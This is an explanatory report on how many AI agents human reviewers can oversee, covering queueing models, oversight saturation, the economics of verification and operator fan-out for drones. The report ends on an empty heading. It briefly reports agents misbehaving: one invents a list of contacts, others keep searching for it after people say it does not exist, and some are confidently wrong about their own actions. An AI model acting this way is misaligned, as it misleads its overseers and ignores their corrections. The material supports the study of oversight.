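# Human oversight capacity for large fleets of autonomous AI agents

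## What oversight capacity is and how to calculate it

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by planning and taking actions with software tools, with little or no step-by-step instruction. Ordinary software follows steps that a programmer wrote in advance, while an agent works out its steps as it goes. Foster (2026) writes in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* that "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal". Most current agents run a large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots, in a loop of planning a step, taking it and observing the outcome. A fleet is many agents running at once under one person, team or organisation.

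A software engineer might run a dozen coding agents, with one fixing a fault in a payment page, another updating an old library, and the rest writing tests or new features. The engineer has delegated execution, which means carrying out a task once somebody has decided what to do and what counts as done. The engineer still has to exercise expert judgement, which means deciding what is worth doing, whether a result is good enough, and what is wrong with it. Each agent occasionally returns with a question, a finished change or a request for permission, and the engineer alone has to deal with all of them.

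Oversight capacity is the amount of agent work that the available people can check in a given time, well enough to catch and correct errors. If an engineer approves work without reading it, that approval isn't oversight and uses none of this capacity.

### Four kinds of oversight

Checking finished work is only one way to oversee an agent. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. All 17 regularly used coding agents, and 12 were the researchers' colleagues at Microsoft. The researchers found four kinds of oversight, which took place at different stages of a task.

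Some oversight happens before the agent has a task. Developers wrote standing instructions about a codebase, listed files that an agent must never delete, and set how much it could do without asking. Dhanorkar and colleagues call this a priori control. In co-planning, the developer and agent draft and revise a plan together, and divide the task into pieces small enough to test separately. Real-time monitoring means watching the agent's log as it works and stopping the agent when it goes off course. Post hoc review means reading, testing and correcting the result.

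Most of the developers never looked at an agent's reasoning while it ran, and the rest only glanced at it. They talked most about post hoc review, but even then they often used substitutes for reading the code. They checked the plan and assumed the agent had followed it, took passing tests as proof that the code was right, or skimmed a summary of the changes. The sample is small, and these developers mostly delegated short tasks, which made live watching easy to skip. Their habits may not carry over to agents that work alone for many hours.

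Live watching also defeats the purpose of using an agent, which is useful because nobody has to follow its every step. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) starts from this objection and places human control before and after the agent's action rather than during it.

The four kinds of oversight also require different amounts of human time as a fleet grows. An hour spent on an instruction file covers every agent that uses the file, whether there are three or three hundred. An hour of post hoc review, at six minutes an item, covers ten items. As a fleet grows, staff shortages therefore appear first in review, which the arithmetic below describes.

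### What a review needs in order to work

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework for Australia's industry department, describes oversight as keeping agent activity visible to the people responsible for it, so that they can interpret it and intervene. Reviewers therefore need the power to stop the activity, as well as time to see what happened, understand it and intervene.

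To see what happened, a reviewer needs more than the agent's own account. One developer in the Microsoft interviews estimated that about one time in ten, an agent was confidently wrong about why it had done something. Work is also harder to understand when the reviewer did not write it. One developer who wanted to change something as small as a font size in agent-written code first spent a good while finding their way around the code. Another simply trusted the agent's use of a library they did not know.

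A person's power to stop an agent depends on when the agent's request arrives. A "human in the loop" may be approving a plan, confirming a payment, watching a log or inspecting a finished product, with different information and delays in each case, though people often use the phrase as if it described one safeguard. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) makes this point and adds the limiting case in which an agent does something irreversible before it asks, so the person is notified but has no control.

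Telling an agent it is wrong may not be enough either. Reid and colleagues recount an experiment from mid-2025 in which four agents with a shared chat and file system were organising an event. One agent invented a list of 93 contacts, and another created an empty file with a matching name. The agents then searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. The humans saw and understood the problem, but the search ended only when a person called it off.

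### The arithmetic for one reviewer

How much of this can one person do? The basic quantity is utilisation, the share of the reviewer's time that incoming reviews take up:

utilisation = agents × review requests per agent per hour × hours per review

Suppose each of the engineer's agents requests a review every 90 minutes (2/3 of a review per hour), and each review takes 6 minutes (1/10 of an hour). With twelve agents, reviews take up 12 × 2/3 × 1/10 = 0.8 of the engineer's time, or 48 minutes of every hour, which leaves 12 minutes free.

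That looks comfortable, but requests do not arrive at even intervals. Three may land within a minute, and then none for a quarter of an hour, and the engineer cannot use the quiet spell to review work that does not exist yet. In the simplest queue model, with random arrivals and one reviewer, the average time from request to answer, including the review itself, is

mean time to an answer = review time ÷ (1 − utilisation)

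With twelve agents, the mean time is 6 ÷ 0.2 = 30 minutes, five times as long as the review itself. With fourteen, utilisation rises to 0.93 and the mean time to 90 minutes, so a one-sixth increase in work triples the mean time. At fifteen agents, utilisation reaches 1 and the queue grows without limit, because the engineer never has spare time to clear the backlog from busy periods.

The model assumes that requests arrive independently of one another, that agents keep working and sending new requests however long the queue is, and that review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones. It also assumes that the reviewer takes requests in order of arrival and does nothing else all day. An engineer who can spend only half of each hour on review reaches the limit at seven or eight agents.

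The spread of review times matters more than one might expect. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, treat human review of AI output as a queue in which review times can have any spread. The average wait before a review begins is then a product of three factors:

mean wait = u ÷ (1 − u) × (1 + c²) ÷ 2 × mean review time

Here u is utilisation and c² is the variance of the review times divided by the square of their mean. With twelve agents, u is 0.8 in each of the following cases. If review times are exponential, c² is 1 and the wait is 24 minutes, or 30 minutes including the review, as found above. If every review took exactly six minutes, c² would be 0 and the total would drop to 18 minutes. If a few very long reviews pushed c² to 4, the total would be 66 minutes.

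Bartolucci and Vivo expect AI work to fall near the bad end of this range. Most drafts need a quick check, but occasionally the reviewer misses an error that later takes hours to repair. In their example, a task takes an hour by hand and an average of 51 minutes with AI, including repairs. Waits are still longer with AI until the workload passes about three-quarters of what the team could handle by hand.

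### When agents stop and wait

Many agents do not carry on while they wait. An agent that needs permission for its next step cannot send a second request until it has an answer to the first, so the queue can never hold more requests than there are agents. Queueing theorists know this as the machine repair problem, after a repairman who looks after a set of machines that break down from time to time. Sztrik (2001), in *Finite-Source Queueing Systems and their Applications*, gives the formula, which in the terms used here is

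mean time to an answer = agents × review time ÷ share of time the reviewer is busy − working time between requests

With twelve agents that each work for 90 minutes and then stop, the reviewer is busy 69 per cent of the time, and the result is 72 ÷ 0.69 − 90, or about 14 minutes. The table compares the two models, counting an agent as idle while it waits for or undergoes review.

| Agents | Utilisation if agents keep working | Mean time to an answer if they keep working | Mean time to an answer if they stop | Agents idle on average if they stop |
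|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.80 | 30 min | 14 min | 1.6 |
| 14 | 0.93 | 90 min | 18 min | 2.3 |
| 15 | 1.00 | no limit | 20 min | 2.7 |
| 20 | 1.33 | no limit | 36 min | 5.7 |
| 30 | 2.00 | no limit | 90 min | 15 |

Overload is easy to miss because no value in the right-hand columns shoots up. The backlog shows up as idle agents. In the model, going from 20 agents to 30 raises finished reviews from about 9.5 an hour to 10, and nearly all the added agent capacity goes unused.

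Sztrik also estimates where this sets in with the saturation number, which is 1 plus the working time divided by the review time. Here it is 1 + 90 ÷ 6 = 16. With perfectly regular timing, sixteen agents could take turns without waiting, but a seventeenth would have to wait. (The "fan-out" that robotics researchers calculate for one operator with several vehicles is closely related.) Owners of idle agents are tempted to let them proceed without asking. That removes the idleness, but if somebody still has to check the work later, the queue again has no limit on its length.

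### What to do when there is too much to review

An engineer whose fleet exceeds the limit can let work wait, skim it, check a sample, escalate only some items, bring in more reviewers or use software for checks, but each option has drawbacks.

Letting work wait protects the quality of each review. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) makes this an explicit rule by capping how much work reaches the reviewers in each period. A temporary surge then leaves a limited backlog, but if the average load stays above the cap, the backlog and the waiting time grow without bound.

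Shortening reviews may save no time overall, because missed faults have to be repaired later. If the engineer cuts each review from six minutes to four, fifteen agents need only two-thirds of the available time. But if the shorter reviews let an extra 5 per cent of items through with a fault, and each fault takes 40 minutes to repair, repairs add an average of two minutes per item. Utilisation then returns to 1, and users also encounter the faults.

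A reviewer who is neither lazy nor biased may still skim when the queue is long. Bartolucci and Vivo work out the checking rule that best balances the harm from missed errors against the harm from delay. Under this rule, a reviewer passes a draft unchecked if its apparent risk of error is below a threshold, which rises with congestion. In their numerical example, when risky drafts become more common, the queue lengthens and the threshold rises from about 11 per cent to 33 per cent. Drafts with a 25 per cent chance of containing an error then go through unchecked, even though there are more of them.

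Random sampling has a more specific weakness. Thirty-eight agents working at the same pace produce about 1,000 items in a 40-hour week, which would take 100 hours to review. Suppose the engineer reviews 50 of them at random, which takes five hours.

- If 100 of the 1,000 items share a fault, the sample will contain at least one of them with a probability above 99 per cent.
- If 10 items have it, the probability is about 40 per cent.
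- If a single item has it, the probability is 5 per cent, and the engineer would have to read 950 items to raise it to 95 per cent.

These figures assume that the reviewer recognises the fault every time they see it. A reviewer who recognises it seven times in ten has a 30 per cent chance of finding it in the middle case, instead of 40. Even with the common fault, a sample of 50 finds about five bad items and leaves 95 in place. Sampling therefore works for errors with a shared cause, which the engineer can trace and then fix across the fleet, but it is close to useless for catching an isolated error such as one deleted database.

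The obvious improvement is to choose items for review by risk. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) recommends that agents proceed with routine work within declared limits and pause where human judgement would materially change the outcome. Foster describes the choice as weighing the burden of interruption against the risk of autonomous action. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, quantified this trade-off by simulating 125 agent actions, many of them chosen to be hard to classify. The simulated reviewer is perfectly reliable up to a set number of reviews and then gets steadily worse. When that number was 25, the best policy sent 64 per cent of actions to the reviewer and let 42 per cent of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57 per cent when every action was sent for review.

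The study used no human reviewers. Its result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, a decline known as approval fatigue, and its high failure rates reflect a deliberately difficult set of actions. It does show that if reviewers tire in roughly this way, asking them about every action can be less safe than asking about only some. Escalation also requires someone to decide which actions are risky, and those judgments can vary widely. Turan had a language model label the same 125 actions in three different roles, and it marked 87 as safe in the "pragmatic" role but only 45 in the "cautious" one.

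Adding reviewers helps a great deal when they are interchangeable. With fifteen agents and the same assumptions as before, a second reviewer sharing the queue cuts the mean time to an answer to eight minutes. This requires a second salary, and often the right person is not available at any salary. Bartolucci and Vivo measure capacity by the attention of the few people who can handle the difficult cases rather than by headcount, and this seems right.

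Automated checks reduce the number of requests that people must review. If tests settle a third of the requests, utilisation for fifteen agents falls from 1 to 0.67. But the remaining requests are likely to be harder, and if they take nine minutes each instead of six, utilisation returns to 1. Somebody must also write the tests and take responsibility for them, as one of the developers in the Microsoft interviews insisted. Using another AI model as the reviewer avoids some of that labour, but Reid and colleagues warn that such a model may make the same errors as the agents it checks, and so approve those errors.

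### Oversight saturation

Reid and colleagues use the term oversight saturation for when agents produce more activity than reviewers can attend to. They describe several ways scrutiny weakens. Reviewers develop automation bias, trusting the machine's output instead of forming their own view. Repeated requests wear them down until they approve by reflex. Over time, they may also lose the skills the job requires.

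A reviewer can be saturated even when the queue is short. Suppose the engineer moves from twelve agents to thirty and, without quite deciding to, spends 2.4 minutes on each review instead of six. Utilisation is still 0.8, and the mean time to an answer falls from 30 minutes to 12. A dashboard showing these figures would not reveal that each item now gets less than half the attention. Reid and colleagues warn that saturation can persist in this way for a long time before any particular failure gets through.

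Detecting it requires testing the reviewers directly. The framework suggests slipping known errors into the stream of requests and comparing how many the reviewers catch with how many they catch when they have ample time. It also suggests tracking approvals per hour, the time spent on each item and how often reviewers overrule an agent. An organisation can use these measurements to set a maximum load per reviewer for each level of risk. When the load exceeds that maximum, Reid and colleagues recommend slowing the agents down, pausing the less important ones or adding reviewers.

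## The economic argument that checking becomes the scarce input

Slowing agents down and adding reviewers both cost money, so a shortage of oversight capacity should show up in prices. If execution becomes very cheap and judgement does not, buyers will pay mostly for judgement.

A task that needs ten hours of execution and one hour of judgement, all at $100 an hour, costs $1,100, of which judgement is 9 per cent. If agents make execution 100 times cheaper, execution costs $10 and the whole task costs $110, of which judgement is 91 per cent. The task becomes only ten times cheaper, and even free execution could not bring its cost below $100.

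An expert who did all eleven hours of each task alone finished between three and four tasks in a 40-hour week. With agents, the same expert could finish 40, or 32 at a more realistic utilisation of 0.8. But for an expert who already had ten assistants, the hour of judgement already limited output, so agents save the assistants' wages without increasing the number of tasks finished.

### When the pay for judgement rises

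Judgement can make up a larger share of a task's cost without being paid more. In the example, an hour of judgement still costs $100. Its price rises only if buyers want many more tasks once tasks are cheap, and only a limited group of people can do the extra judging.

The table shows this calculation for a simple market in which the hours of judging offered rise in proportion to pay. The elasticity of demand measures how strongly purchases respond to price. Halving the price doubles purchases if the elasticity is 1 and raises them by about 41 per cent if it is 0.5.

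| Elasticity of demand | Who can judge | Human judging per task | Pay per hour of judging | Tasks completed, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | the same experts | 1 hour | $100 | the same |
| 0.5 | the same experts | 1 hour | $219 | 2.2 times |
| 1 | the same experts | 1 hour | $327 | 3.3 times |
| 1 | the experts and everyone who used to do the execution | 1 hour | $95 | 10.5 times |
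| 0.5 | the same experts | 6 minutes | $79 | 7.9 times |
| 1 | the same experts | 6 minutes | $285 | 28.5 times |

Pay triples in the third row, but it falls slightly below its old level if the people who lost the execution work can judge just as well. In the last two rows, AI does nine-tenths of the judging. That cuts pay when demand is sluggish, but when demand is responsive, buyers order so many more tasks that experts still earn nearly three times as much. If AI does all of the judging, buyers no longer need to pay for human time.

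### Judgement as a complement

Economists call two goods complements when a fall in the price of one makes the other more valuable. In their book *Prediction Machines*, Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb argue that AI lowers the cost of prediction and so raises the value of its complement, judgement. Justified Posteriors' *Avi Goldfarb on Prediction Machines* revisits this argument. For example, a cheap, accurate diagnosis is worth more to a doctor who knows what to do about it.

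Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, extend this to any tool that helps people think, and separate two kinds of judgement. Opportunity judgement is the ability to see what could be better. Payoff judgement is knowing which action suits a given situation. In their simplest case, a worker improves a product round by round until no further improvement comes to mind:

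value of the whole job = γ ÷ (1 − γ) × net gain per improvement

Here γ is the probability that the worker spots another improvement in each round. The expected number of improvements is one at γ = 0.5 and nine at γ = 0.9, so a tool that adds $100 to the net gain per improvement is worth $100 to a worker with the lower γ and $900 to one with the higher. The tool therefore makes skill at spotting improvements more valuable. It makes skill at carrying them out less valuable, because it does more of that work. Payoff judgement usually gains value too, unless the tool leads people to cut their own effort so far that results get worse.

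### Two cost curves

In that account a person still operates the tool. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, instead assume agents that plan and learn for themselves, and so take over much of the judgement that Agrawal and his co-authors reserve for people. They argue that verification, or finding out whether an agent did the right thing, stays scarce. A person who can judge one agent's output may still be unable to judge a hundred agents at once, which is the queue from the previous section applied to a whole economy.

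Their argument rests on two costs, which differ from task to task:

cost to automate = complexity of the task ÷ (computing power × accumulated knowledge)

cost to verify = expert's pay × time until the truth comes out ÷ expert's experience

The cost to automate keeps falling because computing power and stored knowledge can grow quickly. But the cost to verify depends on experience, which people build up slowly.

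The "time until the truth comes out" is milliseconds for a compiler error and years for a venture capital investment. Catalini and colleagues multiply an expert's pay by this full time, even when reading the proposal took an afternoon, because they reason that the expert remains answerable until the outcome is known. But one person can be answerable for many decisions at once, so the result is closer to the price of carrying a risk than to a count of working hours. More reviewers can relieve a shortage of hours, but a shortage of people willing to carry risk calls for something more like insurance.

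More experience does not always make verification cheaper either. If pay is proportional to experience raised to the power of 1.2, an expert with twice the experience costs 15 per cent more per verified item.

In the model, firms hand a task to agents when the cost to automate is below a person's pay, and they can afford to check it when the cost to verify is below their verification budget. These two thresholds divide all work into four zones:

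| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone: agents do the work and people check it | Runaway risk zone: agents do the work and nobody checks it properly |
| **Expensive to automate** | Human artisan zone: people do the work and others can check it | Pure tacit zone: people do the work and its quality is hard to establish |

Catalini and colleagues call the difference between the two capacities the measurability gap:

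gap = share of tasks cheap to automate − share of tasks affordable to verify

The gap is a rough gauge. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, agents can do 40 cheaply and people can afford to verify 55, but only 25 tasks are in both groups. The gap is minus 15 percentage points, which looks like spare checking capacity, yet agents can cheaply do 15 tasks that people can't afford to verify, and these are in the runaway risk zone. The economists acknowledge this problem. The gap becomes exact only in the limit where agents can do every task, when it equals the share that nobody can afford to verify.

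### Work that nobody verifies

If firms stopped at the edge of the safe zone, scarce verification would merely slow the spread of agents. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to go further, because each firm keeps the savings from automation and bears only part of the damage when unchecked work fails. They measure the damage as

hidden loss = (1 − alignment) × (1 − verified share) × amount of agent work

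where alignment runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely agents follow what people want. Take 1,000 units of agent work with 600 verified and an alignment of 0.9. The hidden loss is 0.1 × 0.4 × 1,000 = 40 units. If the fleet triples and the reviewers still verify only 600 units, the loss is 0.1 × 0.8 × 3,000 = 240. Three times the work brings six times the loss.

Catalini and colleagues give the example of a codebase that passes all its functional tests but has a vulnerability deep in its dependencies. The firm counts the code as finished, and the cost comes later. They expect firms to keep paying for experts in fields such as healthcare and finance, where failure is expensive for the firm itself, and to drop them where the harm is spread thinly over other people. Stricter liability would raise verification budgets. Using AI reviewers would lower the measured cost of checking, but they assume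 such reviewers share the agents' blind spots, a concern similar to one raised in the Australian framework.

The model counts only verified agent work as production, so the other 400 units in the example add nothing, even though agents with an alignment of 0.9 presumably get most of them right. Much real work is useful without a formal check, and a model that gave unchecked work partial credit would show a weaker bottleneck.

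The model also gives judgement a smaller role than the opening example does. It combines the two inputs as

effective labour = judgement^(1 − α) × execution^α

With α at 0.5, four times as much verified execution doubles effective labour and doubles what another unit of judgement adds to it. This makes judgement more valuable, but if each input is paid what it adds, judgement's share of the labour bill stays at one half however cheap execution becomes. A jump from 9 to 91 per cent requires that no amount of execution can replace the hour of judgement, but extra execution often can. For example, a team might have agents write ten versions of a program and keep the fastest one that passes the tests, so an expert doesn't have to choose the best design in advance.

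### Fewer juniors and codified experts

Verification also depends on a supply of experienced people, and Catalini and colleagues think automation erodes it. Juniors traditionally learned by doing routine work. When agents do that work, firms save money now and have fewer people later who can tell good work from bad. The economists call this the missing junior loop, and cite falling employment among young workers in AI-exposed jobs as early evidence. In its simplest form:

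yearly change in experience = time spent on execution + time spent on practice − d × experience

The last term is experience that fades or goes out of date. In the long run, experience settles at (execution + practice) ÷ d. If d is 0.1 and people spend half their time on execution and none on practice, experience settles at 5. If agents then take over most of the execution, leaving people to spend only 0.1 of their time on it, experience drifts down towards 1, and the cost to verify rises towards five times its old level at unchanged pay. The change is slow, and after ten years experience is about 2.5 and verification costs twice as much as it did. Spending 0.2 of people's time on realistic practice, such as simulated cases, would keep experience at 3 in the long run.

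The equation questionably omits any experience gained from checking other people's or agents' work. Under this equation, a junior who spent a year reviewing agents' code beside a senior colleague would learn nothing. Reviewing may teach less than writing does, but it surely teaches something, and the size of the problem depends heavily on the difference.

Experienced people face a different threat, which Catalini and colleagues call the codifier's curse. An expert who corrects an agent's contract or grades its answers leaves a record, and developers can use that record to train the next agent. In the model,

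growth in stored knowledge = research + β × time spent on judgement

where β is the share of expert work that digital systems capture. More stored knowledge lowers the cost to automate, so the experts help to remove the need for their own work. Refusing does little good, since another expert with similar knowledge can sell the same corrections.

The curse is uncertain because codified expertise can lower the cost of verification as well as the cost of automation. Catalini and colleagues recommend audited records and registers of past incidents to make verification cheaper. The same file of corrections might both train an agent and help a less experienced reviewer catch the agent's mistakes. It is unclear which effect is larger, and their core model leaves out the effect of experts' corrections on automation to keep the mathematics manageable.

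*A Model of the Babbage Firm* (Gans, 2025) treats codifying knowledge as an investment. It works out when specialists should give up some output today to write down what they have discovered, so that generalists can do more later. A firm short of reviewers gains from this, but whether the specialist shares in the gain depends on contracts and on who owns the record.

### What users contribute to coding sessions

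Catalini and colleagues draw their curves with illustrative numbers rather than estimates. The closest large body of evidence on how people and agents divide the work comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 interactive sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI model read each transcript, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each one to the user or the agent.

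Users made about 70 per cent of planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as done, but only about 20 per cent of execution decisions, such as which files to change. This fits the division of labour in both economic accounts, though the agent already made nearly a third of the planning decisions.

The AI model also rated each user's expertise at the particular task on a five-point scale. An accountant with no Python experience could rate as an expert if they knew exactly which rules a reconciliation script had to enforce. One instruction from a novice typically led to about five actions and 600 words of output, compared with twelve actions and 3,200 words for an expert. Much of that difference comes from the kinds of work people brought. After Anthropic adjusted for the type and value of the task, the user's occupation, the month and the AI model in use, each step up the scale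 was associated with 9 per cent more actions and 13 per cent more output. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to about 41 per cent more actions and 63 per cent more output.

Users with more expertise also succeeded more often. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if the user appeared to achieve their goal and the transcript contained hard evidence, such as passing tests. Novices reached this standard in 15 per cent of sessions, and users rated intermediate or higher in 28 to 33 per cent. When a session ran into trouble, novices still reached verified success 4 per cent of the time, and experts 15 per cent. Novices abandoned 19 per cent of troubled sessions without any code written, compared with 5 to 7 per cent for everyone else.

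Being a programmer mattered less than understanding the problem. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34 per cent of the time and everyone else 29 per cent. A working knowledge of the problem brought most of the benefit. That helps anyone short of reviewers, but it weakens the case for paying the very best experts a large premium. If intermediate users do nearly as well, the people who can judge the work adequately outnumber the top specialists, which moves the market towards the $95 row of the table.

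However, the rating of expertise depended partly on what users asked the agent to verify, and verified success required evidence such as passing tests. A user who asks for tests is therefore more likely both to be rated an expert and to leave proof of success, even if the finished code is no better. On the looser measure, which needs no such proof, 77 per cent of novice sessions at least partly succeeded, compared with 91 to 92 per cent for intermediate users and above, so the gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Anthropic also could not see whether anyone used the work, and it left out non-interactive sessions, where agents run with the least supervision.

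### AI alone and AI with people

A randomised trial gives a less favourable picture of human judgement. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025), over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers completed professional tasks either unaided or with one of 13 language models. The tasks took about 26 minutes on average. Participants earned $15 for acceptable work and another $15 if experienced professionals in their field graded it at least 5 out of 7.

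Overall, AI raised base earnings per minute from $0.69 to $1.24 and the average grade from 3.32 to 3.91. Each year of model progress cut the time per task by about 8 per cent.

Merali then compared people alone, people with AI, and AI alone on the analytical and writing tasks, which needed no outside tools. People alone averaged 3.52. People with AI averaged about 4.3, and this barely changed with the strength of the model. AI alone improved by about half a grade for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model, and the best models averaged above 6.

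People improved the mediocre drafts of the weaker models, which scored 3.3 to 3.7 alone, but with the strongest they made the work worse. On average, a participant who had submitted the best model's answer unchanged would have scored more than a point above the bonus threshold.

Adding judgement lowered the quality, which seems to conflict with the argument that judgement is the valuable input. Merali suggests that users settle for a fixed standard, and that they can improve only output that is not much better than their own. Flat pay per task may also have encouraged participants to finish quickly. Most of them came from an online research platform. Nearly four-fifths had at least three years' experience, but they had little stake in the result beyond the bonus. They were also editing and prompting, which is a broader job than accepting or rejecting finished work.

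Even so, the trial shows that human judgement does not always add value to work done by AI. It adds value when the person can recognise better work than the machine produces. A reviewer who cannot do this takes up scarce time and may reject or spoil good output. But Merali knew only from experienced professionals' grades that the models' answers were better. The graders' judgement was scarce and useful, although the participants' often was not.

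The trial provides less evidence about agents. Gains in total earnings were much smaller on tasks that required several steps with outside software ($0.34 a minute) than on the analytical tasks ($1.58 a minute). But participants used a plain chat interface, and the models could not operate the software themselves.

### How long the advantage could last

The same economics can be used to argue that the advantage is temporary. High pay for judgement gives AI developers a reason to automate it, and every recorded expert decision gives them data to do so. Catalini and colleagues expect a task to move from people to agents once someone can reliably measure whether it was done well. In Merali's trial, the best models already produced better analytical work than the professionals. Anthropic says that if expertise starts to make less difference to success in coding, models are probably supplying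 the judgement that users now bring.

Agrawal and colleagues reply that better tools can make full automation less attractive. An automated system needs its judgement specified in advance, while a person can adapt theirs to each case. Small losses of flexibility add up over many rounds of improvement. If a person has a 0.9 probability of spotting the next improvement and the automated system has a 0.81 probability, the formula above gives 9 improvements for the person and about 4.3 for the system. A better tool makes each improvement more valuable, so more value is lost when the automated system misses them.

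The reply works only while the flexibility gap persists, and Agrawal and colleagues hold the gap fixed as tools improve. Catalini and colleagues dispute that assumption because agents that learn from experience would narrow the gap. At a probability of 0.891, the system makes 8.2 improvements compared with the person's 9, and a modest cost saving would justify full automation. Agents that revise their plans mid-task already fit poorly with the assumption that judgement is fixed in advance. The complement argument is therefore much stronger as a description of tools than as a forecast about agents.

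A different defence of human judgement concerns values. In *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (Euchner and Agrawal, 2025), Agrawal argues that machines predict well but only people can weigh values, preferences and trade-offs. A hospital board choosing between shorter waits and longer appointments has to decide which matters more, and a forecast can't settle that. An AI model could perhaps predict the board's choice accurately, but the choice would still be the board's to make. This need for human judgement seems likely to last, but it may not take up many hours, because a board can set a policy once and agents can apply it thousands of times.

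Liability has a similar limit. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to earn money by accepting liability for agents' work and paying when it fails, which requires a person or company that a court can hold responsible. But an insurer can cover thousands of decisions without reading each one if it knows roughly how often they go wrong. Someone competent has to check a sample to estimate that rate, and check again whenever the agents or their tasks change.

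## One operator and many vehicles, from drones to robotaxis

Robotics researchers were measuring how many machines one person can supervise long before companies ran fleets of AI agents. In the 2000s, a military drone needed several operators, and the US Department of Defense wanted one person to operate several drones. The measures researchers developed for drones and ground robots now apply to driverless taxis, but a power cut in 2025 showed that these measures are incomplete.

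### Neglect time, interaction time and fan-out

A robot that nobody attends to usually works well for a while and then runs into trouble. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, define neglect time as how long it can go unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to get it working properly again. Fan-out, the number of robots one operator can run at once, follows from the two:

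fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If a robot works for 10 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of help, it takes up 2 of every 12 minutes of an operator's time, so one operator can run 10 ÷ 2 + 1 = 6 robots. This is the same quantity as the saturation number in the queueing model, and it relies on the same perfect timing.

A higher fan-out is not always an improvement. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time, because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle. At half speed, the robot in the example has a neglect time of 20 minutes and a fan-out of 11, but the eleven slow robots cover only as much ground as six at full speed.

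Interaction time is also hard to measure because most of it is thinking. The operator has to choose a robot, understand its situation, plan what it should do and turn the plan into commands. Olsen and Goodrich suspect that understanding the situation limits fan-out more than anything else, however capable the robots become, and that it takes longer as the number of robots grows. An interface can choose the next robot automatically, but the operator may then need extra time to understand why it was chosen. A poor measure of need can also make things worse. For example, an interface that picks whichever robot is making the least progress will keep returning the operator to one with a broken wheel.

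In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood measure fan-out and how long a robot stays active, then calculate interaction effort from those, so they don't have to time the operator's thoughts. A researcher can measure fan-out directly by giving an operator more robots than anyone could handle and counting how many are working properly on average.

Another approach is to measure how much attention an operator has left while controlling one robot. In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) treat this as free time that the operator can use to control more robots. Olsen and Goodrich describe an earlier experiment in which participants did mental arithmetic while driving a robot by remote control. Participants completed many more sums with the more autonomous of two control schemes, and the difference was statistically significant despite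 the small sample.

### Waiting for the operator

The formula leaves out the time a robot spends waiting for help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add it to the interaction time:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

A robot may wait because the operator is busy with another robot or hasn't noticed that it needs help. The table shows how much the correction matters, with all times in minutes.

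| Neglect time | Interaction time | Waiting time | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| 10 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 11 |
| 10 | 1 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 20 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

If each robot waits three minutes for the operator, the original robot's fan-out falls from 6 to 3. The wait also removes most of the benefit of a better interface. Halving the interaction time raises fan-out from 6 to 11 without the wait, but only from 3 to 3.5 with it. A faster operator would shorten some of the wait, but not the part that comes from failing to notice that a robot needs attention.

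Waiting counts against the operator even when the operator isn't busy. In the second row, three robots need only 6 minutes of help in each 15-minute cycle, which leaves the operator free 60 per cent of the time. But both versions of the formula define fan-out as the number of robots at which, on average, one is below standard at any given moment, and a waiting robot is below standard whether the operator is busy or inattentive.

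### Experiments with drone operators

Cummings and Mitchell tested the correction on 12 people. Most were officers or trainee officers with some piloting experience, though none had operated drones professionally. Each supervised four simulated drones attacking air defences. The drones flew themselves, and the operator changed their plans when something unexpected happened. Everyone completed two half-hour sessions, one with 7 plan changes and one with 13.

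The researchers also varied the help the operators received. One group worked from a table of times and targets, and a second from a colour-coded timeline. A third group had a timeline that also warned of busy periods ahead and suggested ways to avoid them. For a fourth group, the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds.

Drones waited longest when the operator hadn't noticed a problem, an average of 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds when the operator was busy with another drone. Including all the waits lowered the predicted fan-out in the busier sessions by 36 per cent with automatic firing and by up to 67 per cent with other types of help.

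Operators who received warnings and suggestions did surprisingly badly in the busier session. The tool was meant to reduce their workload, but it gave them something else to attend to. They spent their spare moments trying to perfect the schedule and lost track of what the drones were doing. Long queues built up late in the session, when several difficult changes arrived together.

These comparisons are tentative because each group had only three people. Everyone had four drones, so the experiment shows how the formula's prediction changes but does not show an operator's performance collapsing at a particular number of vehicles.

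Studies of operator workload suggest a limit well below full utilisation. Cummings and Mitchell cite several earlier studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. In a later simulation with 74 participants, vehicles waited longer for attention when operators were busier. By the 70 per cent standard, the engineer in the first section should supervise at most ten coding agents, because twelve take up 80 per cent of the working day. That threshold comes from vehicle control and may differ for reading code.

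Too little work is also a problem. Cummings and Mitchell cite research showing that bored or complacent operators lose track of the situation, so they are slow to notice when something goes wrong. Giving a bored operator more machines may help for a time, but it leaves the operator with less spare attention when many of the machines need help at once.

### How robotaxi companies use remote assistants

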